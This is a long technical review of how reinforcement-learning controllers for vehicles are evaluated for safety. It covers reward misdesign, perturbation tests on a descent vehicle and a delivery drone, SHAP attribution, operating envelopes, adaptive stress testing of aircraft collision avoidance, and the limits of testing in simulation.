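Suppose policy A returns 100 in 99.9% of runs and −1,000 in the remaining 0.1%, because the vehicle crashes. Policy B returns 95 every time. A's mean return is:

$$0.999 \times 100 + 0.001 \times (-1{,}000) = 98.9$$

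A therefore beats B by 3.9 points, although it will crash about ten times in 10,000 runs.

More data would not change this ranking, because A's mean return really is higher. The standard deviation of A's returns is about 35, so after 10,000 runs the 95% confidence interval for its mean would be about 98.2 to 99.6, entirely above B's 95. The difference would be highly significant in an analysis of variance.

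With fewer runs, the testers may not see a crash. If they run A 256 times, as Flageat and colleagues did with their policies, there is a 77% chance that every run succeeds. A then appears to always return 100 and looks better than B in every respect.

Measures that resist outliers make A look even better, because the outliers here are the crashes. The interquartile mean of A's returns is 100. Their median absolute deviation is zero, because more than half of the runs return exactly the median, so A stays ahead on the lower confidence bound however large $\alpha$ is.

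### Other reasons a higher return does not certify a policy

Even if no policy in the comparison had a rare failure, the comparison would only rank the policies against each other, while a certification requirement is a fixed limit. Raz and colleagues tested a descent controller that took 35.5 seconds to come down, against 27.1 seconds for a calculated optimal trajectory, but it still met both end conditions, on altitude and flight path angle. Conversely, the best of ten dangerous policies would rank first and should still fail certification.

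The reward may also describe safety poorly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. For the nine where the calculation was possible, it compared the return for a car that crashes halfway through its trip with the return for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

The paper then asks how much crash risk each reward function accepts in exchange for completed trips. This depends on the probability of success $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

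$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

The same formula applies to the two-policy example. If staying on the ground returns 0, a successful flight 100 and a crash −1,000, then $p$ is about 0.91. Any policy that crashes on fewer than one flight in 11 scores better than not flying. Even with a crash penalty ten times the reward for success, the comparison can favor a policy whose crash rate no passenger would accept.

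None of the nine driving rewards required a car to be safer than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. Even under the strictest reward, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for such drivers and still be rated acceptable. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, which the paper says should not be held to real-world standards, but that exception does not apply to the other eight.

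Reward shaping is part of the problem. To speed up learning, designers add rewards for behaviour that usually helps, such as staying in lane. But a penalty for changing lanes could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The paper confidently identified shaping in 13 of the 19 publications it surveyed.

Test episodes usually come from the same distribution as the training episodes. Flageat and colleagues deliberately used the same noise in both, which is sensible for comparing algorithms. For a vehicle, though, such tests miss any condition that the designers forgot to simulate. Episode length also affects the results. Patterson and colleagues found that one algorithm looked better and more consistent when episodes stopped after 200 steps instead of 10,000, because a policy that got stuck had less time to lose reward.

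These experiments also tend to test the policy without the rest of the vehicle, which leaves out sensor and actuator errors. A policy that earns more reward than another with perfect actuators might earn less with real ones, because it relies on more precise movements.

Finally, the average over many training runs measures an algorithm's performance, but an aircraft carries one frozen policy. Patterson and colleagues compare the algorithm to a breed of laboratory rat and the policy to an individual rat. Even if an algorithm produces good policies in 95% of runs, the policy on the aircraft may come from the other 5%. Developers have to test that policy itself, preferably in new episodes, because if they chose it for its high score in the original ones, part of that score was probably luck.

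### Whether a better objective closes the gap

Choosing a better reward doesn't fully solve these problems, because a policy can offset any finite crash penalty by earning enough reward elsewhere. In the example, a crash penalty of more than 4,900 would put B ahead of A, and a penalty of 10,000 would lower A's mean to 89.9. But with that penalty, a third policy that returns 100 and crashes once in 10,000 runs would average about 99 and rank above B.

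A very large collision penalty can also spoil training, because a policy that still drives badly may learn that it does best by never moving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves. This could solve the training problem, but the designers still have to know the proper value.

Testers can ignore the training reward and score each run 1 if it meets every safety requirement and 0 if it does not. The mean score is then the share of runs that pass, which they can compare with a fixed limit. This is much closer to what a certifier needs, but testers must then estimate a failure rate, and bounding a small failure rate takes a great many trials.

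A second reply is to keep safety out of the reward and make it a constraint. In a common version of this, training looks for the policy with the highest expected return whose expected cost stays within a limit:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

$J_C$ is the expected total cost of a run and $d$ is the limit. If a crash costs 1 and $d$ is 0.0001, the limit is one crash in 10,000 runs. A's expected cost is 0.001, so it fails however high its return is, and B passes. This is an improvement, because a higher return cannot make up for crashing more often than the limit allows. However, it covers only the hazards the designers list, and the limit still applies to an average. If the cost measures how far the vehicle exceeds its load limit, many runs with no excess can offset one that breaks a wing. Flageat and colleagues note that in many applications the constraints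 need to hold only with high probability. Training a policy to satisfy a constraint also does not prove that it will.

A third reply is to judge policies by their worst runs, using CVaR. The worst 1% of A's runs consist of the 0.1% that crash and another 0.9% that return 100:

$$\frac{0.1 \times (-1{,}000) + 0.9 \times 100}{1} = -10$$

B scores 95 on the same measure, so it wins easily. But the result depends on how much of the tail the tester includes. Over the worst 25% of runs, A averages 95.6 and moves ahead again. The measure also works only if the tests contain crashes. In 77% of 256-run experiments, A never crashes and its CVaR is 100.

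The table shows how far each proposal repairs the six weaknesses.

| Weakness of comparing mean returns | Better reward | Cost constraint | Tail-risk measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is a ranking, not a pass or fail | Only if the reward is itself pass or fail and testers set a limit | Yes, for the listed costs | Only if testers also set a minimum |
| The mean conceals rare disasters | Partly, by giving crashes more weight | Partly, because the limit applies to an average | Yes, if the tests contain some |
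| The reward differs from the safety requirement | Yes, if it covers every hazard | Yes, for the listed hazards | No |
| Tests repeat the training conditions | No | No | No |
| Tests leave out the surrounding system | No | No | No |
| Averages describe the algorithm, not the fielded policy | No | No | Only if testers calculate it from runs of that policy |

Changing the objective cannot fix weaknesses in test conditions and integration, because every objective scores the same episodes. If the simulated air is always still, a policy that cannot handle gusts will pass under any objective. Testers have to include gusts, sensor errors and actuator errors in the episodes, and run those episodes with the exact weights the vehicle will carry.

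## Perturbation experiments in simulation

A perturbation test changes the starting conditions, observations, actions or surroundings of a run and records the effect. Testers increase the change until the controller begins to fail, which shows how much disturbance it tolerates. *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (2026), a review of the field, found that research concentrates on robustness and safety. More than half of the papers it covers appeared in 2023 and 2024.

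Testers can't simulate every disturbance, so they have to choose which ones to try. In the descent-vehicle study, Raz and colleagues started from the quantities that can vary and changed them individually and together. A 2026 study of a delivery drone started from the accidents the drone must avoid and worked back to situations that might cause them.

### Six test cases for the descent vehicle

Raz and colleagues built six test cases from three sources of variation: the vehicle's starting conditions, the commands it carries out and the observations the network receives. A journal version, *Explainable AI and Robustness-Based Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning*, followed in 2024.

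| Test case | What the testers changed | Result in the 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting altitude, velocity or flight path angle, one at a time | At ±30%, only high starting altitudes caused failures |
| 2 | All three starting conditions, with 50 sampled combinations | Every run succeeded only within 5% for altitude, 10% for flight path angle and 20% for velocity |
| 3 | The commanded angle, replaced by a fixed one for 5 seconds | The vehicle recovered from changes in the first 20 seconds but not after 25 |
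| 4 | The commanded angle, with a random error added | No failure at up to ±2°, failure at up to ±4° |
| 5 | The altitude reading, replaced for 10 seconds | Little effect in the first 20 seconds unless the error was very large; failure between 20 and 40 seconds |
| 6 | The altitude reading, disturbed by 0.5 to 3 times its value for 5 seconds at random moments | Some runs failed |

The second test case uses Latin hypercube sampling to choose its starting conditions. Ordinary random (Monte Carlo) sampling can put several runs close together and leave gaps elsewhere. Latin hypercube sampling divides the distribution of each quantity into as many equally probable intervals as there are runs and takes one value from each interval. It then combines the altitudes, velocities and angles at random.

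With 50 runs, each interval has a probability of 2%. Raz and colleagues specified a normal distribution of starting altitudes with a mean of 30 km and a spread of 8 km. If the spread is a standard deviation, the top interval begins at about 46 km and exactly one run starts there. With ordinary random sampling, there would be a 36% chance that no run started that high. But the method covers combinations less evenly, so a set of 50 runs will include a very high start and a very fast start but may not include one that is both high and fast.

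The controller completed every descent only when the starting altitude stayed within 5% (1.5 km) of its nominal value. This range is narrow compared with the random starting altitudes used in training, which had a spread of 5 km. Only about a quarter of those starts would have been within 1.5 km of nominal. The controller can apparently fail from altitudes that were common among its 500,000 training episodes, and a tester who checked only the nominal descent would miss these failures.

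The result for flight path angle is harder to interpret. The nominal angle is zero, so the 10% must refer to some other angle, which Raz and colleagues do not give. One possible reference comes from their sampling formula, where the spreads of 8 km in altitude and 0.8 km/s in velocity are both 26.7% of the nominal values. The spread in flight path angle is 5.33°, which is 26.7% of 20°. If 20° is the reference, the controller tolerated a variation of 2°. But the same calculation with the spreads used in training gives a reference of 15° and a tolerance of 1.5°. Engineers can't turn the result into a requirement until they know which is right. Stating the result in degrees would have avoided the problem.

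### Disturbed commands and false readings

Disturbances late in the descent did the most harm. In the third test case, the simulation overrode the network's output and held a different angle for five seconds. Raz and colleagues note that the network changes its commands frequently after the first 20 seconds, which may make an interruption more damaging. A late override also leaves less time to correct the path, about five seconds if it begins at 25 seconds in the 35.5-second descent. In slides from 2021, they place the failures between 25 and 30 seconds and report no effect from moderate overrides in the first 20 seconds. Neither account covers an override that begins between 20 and 25 seconds. Many faults injected at random times will fall in the harmless early part, so it would be better to concentrate the runs on the last 15 seconds.

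The ±2° limit on angle errors discussed earlier comes from the fourth test case. Raz and colleagues found the failure after 1,000 runs with errors of up to ±4°, but they do not state how many runs they made with errors of up to ±2°. If the larger errors cause about one failure in 1,000 runs, a batch of 50 runs would miss it 95% of the time. A smaller batch at ±2° could also have missed a rare failure. Their stated tolerance, "within ±4°", is easy to misread because the failure at ±4° means that the safe limit is lower.

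The last two test cases falsify only the altitude reading, and this affected the descent less than a real change in starting altitude did. Raz and colleagues also mention a possible mismatch between the false reading and the reward, which the simulation calculates from the true altitude. That could matter during training, but it cannot affect how a frozen controller flies, because the controller no longer uses the reward. They plan to add disturbances that act on the vehicle's motion as well as on the reading. Their tests do not include false velocity or flight path angle readings, so the results provide little evidence about how the controller would handle a failed speed sensor.

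### Attributing a command to its inputs

Perturbation tests can locate a failure without explaining it. Raz and colleagues therefore also used Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP), which divides a network's output among its inputs. SHAP builds on a method that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a payoff among players in a cooperative game. Here the players are the four inputs (time, altitude, velocity and flight path angle) and the payoff is the commanded angle of attack.

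The tool represents each output as a sum:

$$f(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i\, z'_i$$

$f(z)$ is the network's output for the observation $z$, and $\phi_0$ is a baseline, the expected output when all the inputs are unknown. $M$ is the number of inputs, $z'_i$ is 1 if input $i$ is present and 0 if absent, and $\phi_i$ is that input's contribution. With all four inputs present, the baseline and the four contributions must add up to the output.

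To find an input's contribution, the tool measures how much revealing that input changes the output, and averages this change over every order in which the inputs can be revealed. Suppose there are two inputs, altitude and velocity, and the baseline command is 2°. Revealing the altitude first raises the command to 8°, and then revealing the velocity raises it to 12°. In the other order, the velocity raises it to 4° and the altitude then raises it to 12°. Altitude contributes 6° in one order and 8° in the other, so its Shapley value is 7°. Velocity contributes 4° and 2°, so its value is 3°. Adding both values to the 2° baseline gives the full 12° command.

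A network needs a number for every input, so the tool replaces a missing one with values from other runs. Raz and colleagues collected about 39,000 data points from 1,000 simulated descents. They took the replacement values from 999 descents and used one successful descent as the test. Substitution can create situations that no vehicle would encounter, such as an altitude of 4 km two seconds after the start. This is a particular concern in a descent, where time, altitude and velocity change together.

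Overall, altitude had the largest influence on the commands, followed by velocity. Time and flight path angle had little influence. The order differed at some moments of the test descent. When the network commanded −8°, velocity had a Shapley value of 3.67 and altitude 1.28. Later, when the command jumped from 0° to 20°, altitude had a value above 5 and velocity almost none. Raz and colleagues suggest that altitude then pushed the command towards a larger angle because the vehicle would otherwise dive below its target.

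However, the published values do not fit this account. Raz and colleagues list the four contributions at six points of the descent, during which the command ranges from −10° to 20°. The contributions add up to 5.58 at all six points, so according to the formula the network's output should be the same each time. The contributions therefore can't explain why the command changed, whichever output the tool was analysing.

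There is also some doubt about which controller they explained. A command of −10° is not one of the network's 11 angles, which are 4° apart. *Test and Evaluation of AI Systems with Explainable AI and Counterfactuals* (Raz and Miller, 2022) shows the same six points but gives the steps as 2°, which would include −10°. The explanation may therefore concern another version of the network. A test report can prevent this doubt by identifying the exact weights used for every result.

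Raz and colleagues attribute the controller's sensitivity to starting altitude partly to the importance of altitude to the network. The two findings are consistent, but the first need not cause the second. A vehicle that starts higher has further to fall and begins in thinner air, where the same angle of attack produces less lift, so its descent would differ even if the network ignored altitude. If the network's reliance on the altitude reading were the main cause, false readings should also have done great harm, but for much of the descent they did not.

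Raz and Miller propose counterfactual testing to go beyond SHAP, which ranks the inputs but doesn't test how the controller performs without them. A tester could remove the most important input or leave only the least important one. A tester could also look for a small, plausible change in as few inputs as possible that would produce a different command. For the descent vehicle, this might be the smallest altitude error that makes the command jump to 20° too early. Raz and Miller describe this as work in progress and have yet to show that it works for a controller whose every command changes the next observation. The existing examples concern single decisions, such as mortgage applications.

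### Comparison with an optimal trajectory

The third part of the study compares the network with a solution from optimal control, which calculates the best possible sequence of commands for a known model. The optimal descent takes 27.1 seconds, while the network's takes 35.5 seconds, about 31% longer. In the optimal solution, the vehicle holds its angle at −20° for more than half of the descent to lose height as fast as possible, then raises it to 20° to level out. The network used more moderate angles at the beginning.

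Part of the difference arises because the optimal solution can change the angle continuously, while the network must pick from a fixed set of options once a second. The reward function did favour the faster descent. On arrival, a successful run earned 80 points multiplied by the fraction of a 50-second limit that remained, so arriving 8.4 seconds sooner would have added about 13 points. Training did not find that solution, perhaps because the policy also had to cope with many other starting conditions.

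Such a comparison gives testers a fixed standard and could also reveal mistakes in the simulation. A network that appeared to descend in 20 seconds would probably be breaking a constraint or exploiting an error in the model. But Raz and colleagues made the comparison only for the nominal start, and many problems that interest users of reinforcement learning have no known optimal solution.

An optimal controller can also be fragile. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Seiler, 2018) uses a known example in which the optimal controller has such poor robustness margins that a small difference between the model and the real machine can make it unstable. A simple reinforcement-learning method, given enough data, converged to this same controller. For the descent vehicle, a network that matched the 27.1 seconds would therefore not necessarily be safer than the slower one.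 The early dive at −20° is already at the limit, so the controller could not command a steeper angle if something went wrong.

### Working back from accidents

The drone study instead starts from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. STPA treats an accident as a failure to keep a system under adequate control, while older methods trace accidents to chains of broken components. STPA suits learned controllers well because they can cause an accident by issuing the wrong command even when every component works.

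Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, describe five steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, with the commands each controller gives and the feedback it receives.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context.
4. Work out why those actions might occur. These explanations are the loss scenarios.
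5. Derive safety requirements that prevent the unsafe actions.

Senczyszyn and colleagues apply the method to a simulated quadcopter that delivers packages in a forest. The quadcopter has GPS, motion sensors and lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The losses include injury, damage to property, damage to the drone and a failed mission. A hazard must be a state of the system itself that designers can try to prevent, such as coming closer than 0.25 m to an obstacle, so strong wind does not count as one.

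The second step is difficult when a single network handles navigation, obstacle avoidance and motor control, because engineers cannot draw a separate box for each function as they can for a conventional drone. Senczyszyn and colleagues instead divide the mission into three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They train the network on the whole mission but test it separately on each phase. They identified the phases by examining successful flights, and say that the division still depends heavily on human judgement.

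They then ask how obstacle avoidance could lead to a hazard. STPA sorts unsafe control actions into four types. The table shows the drone examples alongside examples of the same types for the descent vehicle.

| Type of unsafe action | Drone in the forest | Descent vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Needed but absent | It does not avoid a tree in its path | It never levels out |
| Present in the wrong situation | It makes an avoidance manoeuvre with no obstacle there | It levels out at 20 km |
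| Too early, too late or out of order | It turns away too late | It begins to level out too late |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It does not turn strongly enough to keep its distance | It stops levelling out while still diving |

The drone's entry in the last row describes the strength of the manoeuvre, although the type concerns its duration. Despite this mismatch, testers can still use the list to decide what to look for in a recorded flight. For the descent vehicle, they could focus on the final seconds instead of sampling faults across the whole flight.

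### The drone in wind

Senczyszyn and colleagues trained the drone for 20 million time steps and then concentrated on obstacle avoidance. In each run, the drone started at a fixed distance from a tree, with its target on the other side. They recorded 20 runs as a baseline, in still air with one tree. They also scored how far the drone broke the minimum separation:

$$\text{penalty} = -5 \times \frac{d_{\text{thresh}} - d_{\text{lidar}}}{d_{\text{thresh}}}$$

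Here $d_{\text{thresh}}$ is the required distance and $d_{\text{lidar}}$ is the measured one. With a required distance of 0.25 m, a drone that passes 0.125 m from a tree receives a penalty of −2.5.

| Wind speed | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees in still air, 90% of runs succeeded. The researchers attribute the failures in this test, and most of those in the 9 m/s wind, to manoeuvres of the wrong strength. In the wind, the drone sometimes reacted too weakly and sometimes too strongly. This finding is more useful to a designer than the success rate alone because it identifies a behaviour to correct, although not its cause inside the network. The researchers acknowledge that they can only find correlations between conditions and failures.

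These success rates are rough estimates. They are all consistent with batches of 20 runs. If that was the batch size, the drop from 100% to 95% is a single failed run, and even 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14%. The fall to 55% at 9 m/s is much too large to be due to chance.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn and colleagues, 2026) states that the drone broke the minimum separation even in the still-air baseline runs, all of which succeeded. Slides from September 2025, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), report the same 100% success rate but state that the separation was maintained. The two documents may describe different policies or measure the distance differently, but neither explains the discrepancy. The wind labels also differ. The slides label the 55% result "heavy wind", while *RL-STPA* uses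 "medium wind" for 9 m/s and reports 40% for heavy wind.

If the 2026 account is right, it undermines Senczyszyn and colleagues' own conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 m/s with obstacles like those in the baseline. A 5% failure rate at that speed is high for a drone flying near people, and a violation of the minimum separation is one of the hazards they set out to prevent. The drone can reach its target in every run and still break a safety requirement in some of them. The analysis was worth doing because it required the testers to record the distance as well as the outcome, but they based the operating limit mainly on the outcome.

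### Retraining after a failed test

RL-STPA uses test results to change the training. Senczyszyn and colleagues added a training stage of 3 million time steps for each wind level, in order of increasing wind, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The 2026 paper omits the results for lack of space. The 2025 slides report only that the success rate rose from 55% to 95% after wind was added to the training.

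This suggests that much of the weakness came from the training conditions and that the network could learn the task. But the slides do not give the number of runs behind the 95%, or the results in still air and with other obstacles. A policy trained to react strongly to wind could overreact without it. The retraining plan also uses the same wind levels as the test, so a good score at those levels shows only that the drone handles conditions it has practised. To see whether the improvement carries over, testers could keep some disturbances, such as winds that change direction, out of training and use them only for the final test.

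The slides place this cycle inside a larger procedure, the Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process. It has seven steps:

1. Write the requirements for the learned component.
2. Implement the algorithm and the simulation environment.
3. Define the reward and cost functions and the safety requirements.
4. Train the algorithm.
5. Evaluate and validate the trained policy.
6. Compare the candidates and qualify one.
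7. Integrate it into the system and use it.

Developers repeat the middle steps for every algorithm they consider, and experience in use leads to new requirements. They compare candidates only after each has been through its own safety evaluation, which avoids the mistake of choosing a policy by its return and looking for hazards afterwards. The slides demonstrate the process on the simulated drone. "Qualification" here is a decision by the developers and does not replace certification by an authority.

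### Starting from factors or from hazards

Raz and colleagues choose their tests by asking what could vary. This works well when engineers know the interfaces, because each result gives a tolerance for a particular sensor or actuator. It can also reveal weaknesses nobody had thought to look for, such as the narrow range of starting altitudes. The disadvantage is that the tests use the designers' original definition of success, so a descent that subjected the passengers to an unbearable load would still pass.

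Senczyszyn and colleagues choose their tests by listing what could cause harm. This gives them more to measure and helps them interpret each failure. But the list depends on who writes it, and it does not determine how strong the wind or how noisy a sensor should be in a test. They propose varying sensor noise, blocked views, delays, actuator faults, wind, fog and moving obstacles, but their published results cover only wind and the arrangement of trees.

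The methods also differ in the number of runs. RL-STPA proposes a grid search, which tests combinations of fixed levels. Eight kinds of disturbance with five levels each give 390,625 combinations, and running each 20 times would take almost 8 million runs. Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest sampling the more important regions more heavily to reduce the computation. With Latin hypercube sampling, testers can choose the number of runs regardless of how many disturbances there are, but a small number of runs will cover only a tiny share of the combinations.

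Testers can combine the two approaches, using the hazard analysis to decide what to measure and when in a mission to apply a disturbance, and the list of factors to decide what to vary. For the descent vehicle, they might record the load on the passengers throughout, disturb the commands mainly during the last 15 seconds, and choose the altitudes, velocities and angle errors by Latin hypercube sampling. If testers divide the mission into parts, some runs should still cover the whole mission, because a drone that always begins its obstacle test at a fixed distance may never reach the tree as fast, or as steeply tilted, as it would after real navigation.

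### From test results to an operating envelope

To derive an operating envelope from tests, engineers first set a pass criterion that includes every safety requirement. They then find the conditions under which the controller meets it, leave a margin for uncertainty, and express the envelope in quantities that someone can check before or during operation.

The drone's wind limit is a simple case because an operator can measure the wind and ground the drone when it exceeds 4.5 m/s. However, each test level is a single wind speed, so the tests do not establish how strong a gust is acceptable. A stricter criterion would lower the limit, and if the separation violations in still air are real, the tests do not support any operating envelope until the developers correct the violations.

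For the descent vehicle, the tests suggest limiting the controller to starting altitudes between 28.5 and 31.5 km and velocities between 2.4 and 3.6 km/s. These limits are harder to apply because the operator can't choose where an emergency begins. The operator would have to keep the whole cruise within that altitude range or provide another controller for emergencies outside it. If neither is practical, the developers have to retrain the controller until its envelope covers the planned flights.

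Separate limits on each quantity also define a box-shaped region, but the safe region may have a different shape. A vehicle that tolerates starting 1.5 km too high or 0.6 km/s too fast may not tolerate both together. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ranges of individual parameters from the relations between them, such as how an aircraft's acceptable landing speed depends on weather and visibility. They note that experts can often state the ranges but find many of the relations almost impossible to define in advance.

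The region where a controller succeeds can also contain gaps where it fails. *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers* (2021) examined a learned controller for a robot arm that slides a puck to a goal on a table. The researchers reduced the friction and used test results to build a model that predicts performance across the table. As expected, the model predicted failure near the far edge, where the puck slides too far and falls off. It also predicted failure in one corner on the robot's side, among goals that the arm could otherwise reach by nudging the puck back. A box drawn around the successful goals could easily have included that corner.

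Joining the outermost successful tests with straight lines has the same problem, since the resulting shape can enclose conditions where the system fails. Christensen and colleagues build the envelope from individual data points instead. Each acceptable point gives its surroundings a score that is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines the scores at a new condition $x$ as follows:

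$$s(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(1 - s_i(x)\bigr)$$

$N$ is the number of acceptable points and $s_i(x)$ is the score from the $i$-th one. If two nearby points give scores of 0.5 and 0.4 and the rest give zero, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7. The condition $x$ belongs to the envelope if its total reaches a threshold. If a known unacceptable point also reaches the threshold, the method shrinks the reach of the acceptable points that contribute most to its score until the unacceptable point lies outside the envelope.

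This would suit the descent vehicle, with successful runs as acceptable points and failed runs as unacceptable ones. The envelope could have dents and holes where the tests found failures. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold to limit how often the envelope excludes an acceptable condition, which protects usefulness more than safety. The method guarantees only that the envelope excludes the unacceptable conditions in the data, so it could still include an undiscovered region of failure between two successful runs. They prove that, under stated assumptions, the envelope approaches the true shape as data accumulate, but a test programme with 50 runs is far from that limit.

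### Dependence on the simulator

An envelope measured in simulation describes the simulated vehicle, which may differ from the real one. Raz and colleagues model the descent vehicle as a point moving in a vertical plane, with lift and drag from a published aerodynamic model. It has no control surfaces that need time to move, so a new angle of attack takes effect immediately. None of the six test cases changes the lift, drag, mass or air density. If the real vehicle produces less lift than the model, it may need to begin levelling out earlier, and the measured tolerances may no longer hold. More runs of the same simulation would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this error.

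Testers can reduce this problem by also varying the simulator's own assumptions. They could add lift, drag, mass and air density to the Latin hypercube sample, each varied within its known uncertainty, along with a delay between each command and the vehicle's response. A limit that holds under these changes is more credible. This method still can't test effects that the designers left out of the model, because those effects have no parameters to vary.

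Testing in a second simulator is another check, because some of its approximations will be different. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) trained policies in one common physics simulator (MuJoCo or PyBullet) and tested them in the other. For a simulated running robot, the outcome depended strongly on training settings such as the learning rate. For balancing a pole, the settings made little difference over most of their range. Success on an easy task is therefore a poor guide to success on a difficult one. The paper attributes the loss of performance mainly to how sharply a policy reacts to changes in its inputs. This could be a concern for the descent controller, whose output sometimes jumps by 20° from one second to the next.

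Two simulators can share the same mistake, so a controller that passes in both may still fail in flight. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that real use may expose loss scenarios that simulation cannot capture. Their wind limit and the descent vehicle's ±2° are therefore provisional until engineers compare the simulators with measurements from the real vehicles. Engineers can still use the simulated failures to plan those measurements. For instance, they could start the drone's outdoor flights in winds well below 4.5 m/s and watch its distance from obstacles as the wind increases.

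## Finding rare failures and bounding their rate

The perturbation tests on the descent vehicle and the drone used disturbances that testers fixed in advance or drew at random. Neither approach is likely to produce the unusual sequences of disturbances that cause some failures. Testers need different methods to find such a failure and to estimate how often it will happen in service. A program that searches for failures may find one quickly, but it produces failures far more often than they would occur in service. Random runs produce failures at their true frequency, so a rare one may never appear.

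### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to test a system. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as the wind or the movements of other vehicles. The method requires no knowledge of how the system under test works, so it suits neural networks as well as conventional software.

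Almost any vehicle will fail if the disturbances are extreme enough. An oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment, for example. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure, which requires a model of how probable each disturbance is. The search works as follows:

1. The simulation starts from a fixed initial state.
2. At each time step, the adversary picks a disturbance, and the simulator calculates the next state.
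3. The run ends in a failure or at a time limit, and the adversary receives its reward.
4. The adversary uses the reward to pick better disturbances in the next run. After many runs, it returns the one with the highest total.

The reward has three parts:

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

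$R_E$ is a fixed bonus, and $d$ is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to a failure. The miss distance guides the adversary before it has found any failure. $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability density of disturbance $x$ in state $s$. Adding the log densities is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so among runs that fail, the most likely one scores highest.

Suppose that errors in the descent vehicle's angle of attack are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1°, and that either one error of 4° or four consecutive errors of 1° in the same direction would make the vehicle miss its target. Apart from a constant, an error of $x$ degrees adds $-x^2/2$ to the score. The single large error scores −8 and the four small ones −2 in total, which makes the small errors about 400 times as likely. The adversary would therefore report the four small errors, a pattern that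 random tests would seldom produce.

Lee and colleagues tested aircraft collision avoidance software that they received as a compiled program, so the adversary could not see or set its internal state. The adversary instead picked the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the same solution and explains that the simulator's sensor, aircraft and pilot models are too complicated to control individually. The same seeds always produce the same run, so engineers can replay every failure.

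The search algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, stores the seeds it has tried as branches of a tree. At each stored point $s$ it follows the seed $x$ with the highest value of:

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

$Q(s,x)$ is the estimated total reward after choosing that seed, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the point, $N(s,x)$ is the number of times the algorithm has tried the seed there, and $c$ sets how much it explores. The second term favours seeds with few trials. The algorithm occasionally adds a new seed, and when it reaches a point outside the tree, it finishes the run at random.

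### Near collisions between aircraft

The software was a prototype of ACAS X, which was being developed to replace an older system, TCAS. ACAS X instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Lee and colleagues defined a failure as a near collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. With 2,000 runs per encounter, the adversary found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. Ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. In three-aircraft encounters, the adversary found near collisions in 25 of 100.

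Several failures followed a pattern that engineers could act on. Simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction, and sometimes the two aircraft crossed in altitude during that delay. The aircraft told to climb was then below the other and climbed towards it. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received instructions to hold the same climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

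Other failures are less informative. In some, a pilot first manoeuvred against the instruction, which Lee and colleagues consider very rare in practice. The simulator also left out the earlier traffic warnings that would discourage sudden manoeuvres. A failure that is likely under the disturbance model may therefore be unlikely in real flight. The search also could not find failures caused by sensor noise, because the simulated sensors had none.

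A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. In each of the other 82 encounters, either no near collision was possible from the starting point or the adversary failed to find one.

Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side, each with a different collision avoidance system, and rewarded the adversary when only one system failed. After retraining a controller, testers could use this method to compare the old and new weights and look for situations that the old version handles but the new one does not.

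### Testing the decisions that matter most

*Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that can find every unsafe state if testers have a complete model of the environment. The model must list a finite number of states, the actions available in each and the probability of every outcome.

For each state, the method calculates two probabilities of staying safe. The optimistic estimate assumes that the policy picks the safest action wherever testers have not yet checked it. The pessimistic estimate assumes that it picks the most dangerous one. The policy's true probability in the model lies between them. The method then ranks the states by how much the choice of action matters:

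$$\text{rank}(s) = \max_{a,a'}\bigl(e_{opt}(s,a) - e_{opt}(s,a')\bigr)$$

Here $e_{opt}(s,a)$ is the optimistic estimate of the chance of staying safe after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the estimate is 99% for one action and 40% for another, the rank is 0.59. If the estimates for all actions range from 97% to 98%, the rank is only 0.01, and testers can leave that state until later.

The program checks which action the policy picks in the highest-ranked states and deletes the other actions in those states from the model. It then recalculates both estimates, which move closer together. If the pessimistic estimate for a state reaches the required probability, the policy is safe from that state, whatever it does in the unchecked states. If the optimistic estimate falls below the required probability, the policy is unsafe from that state.

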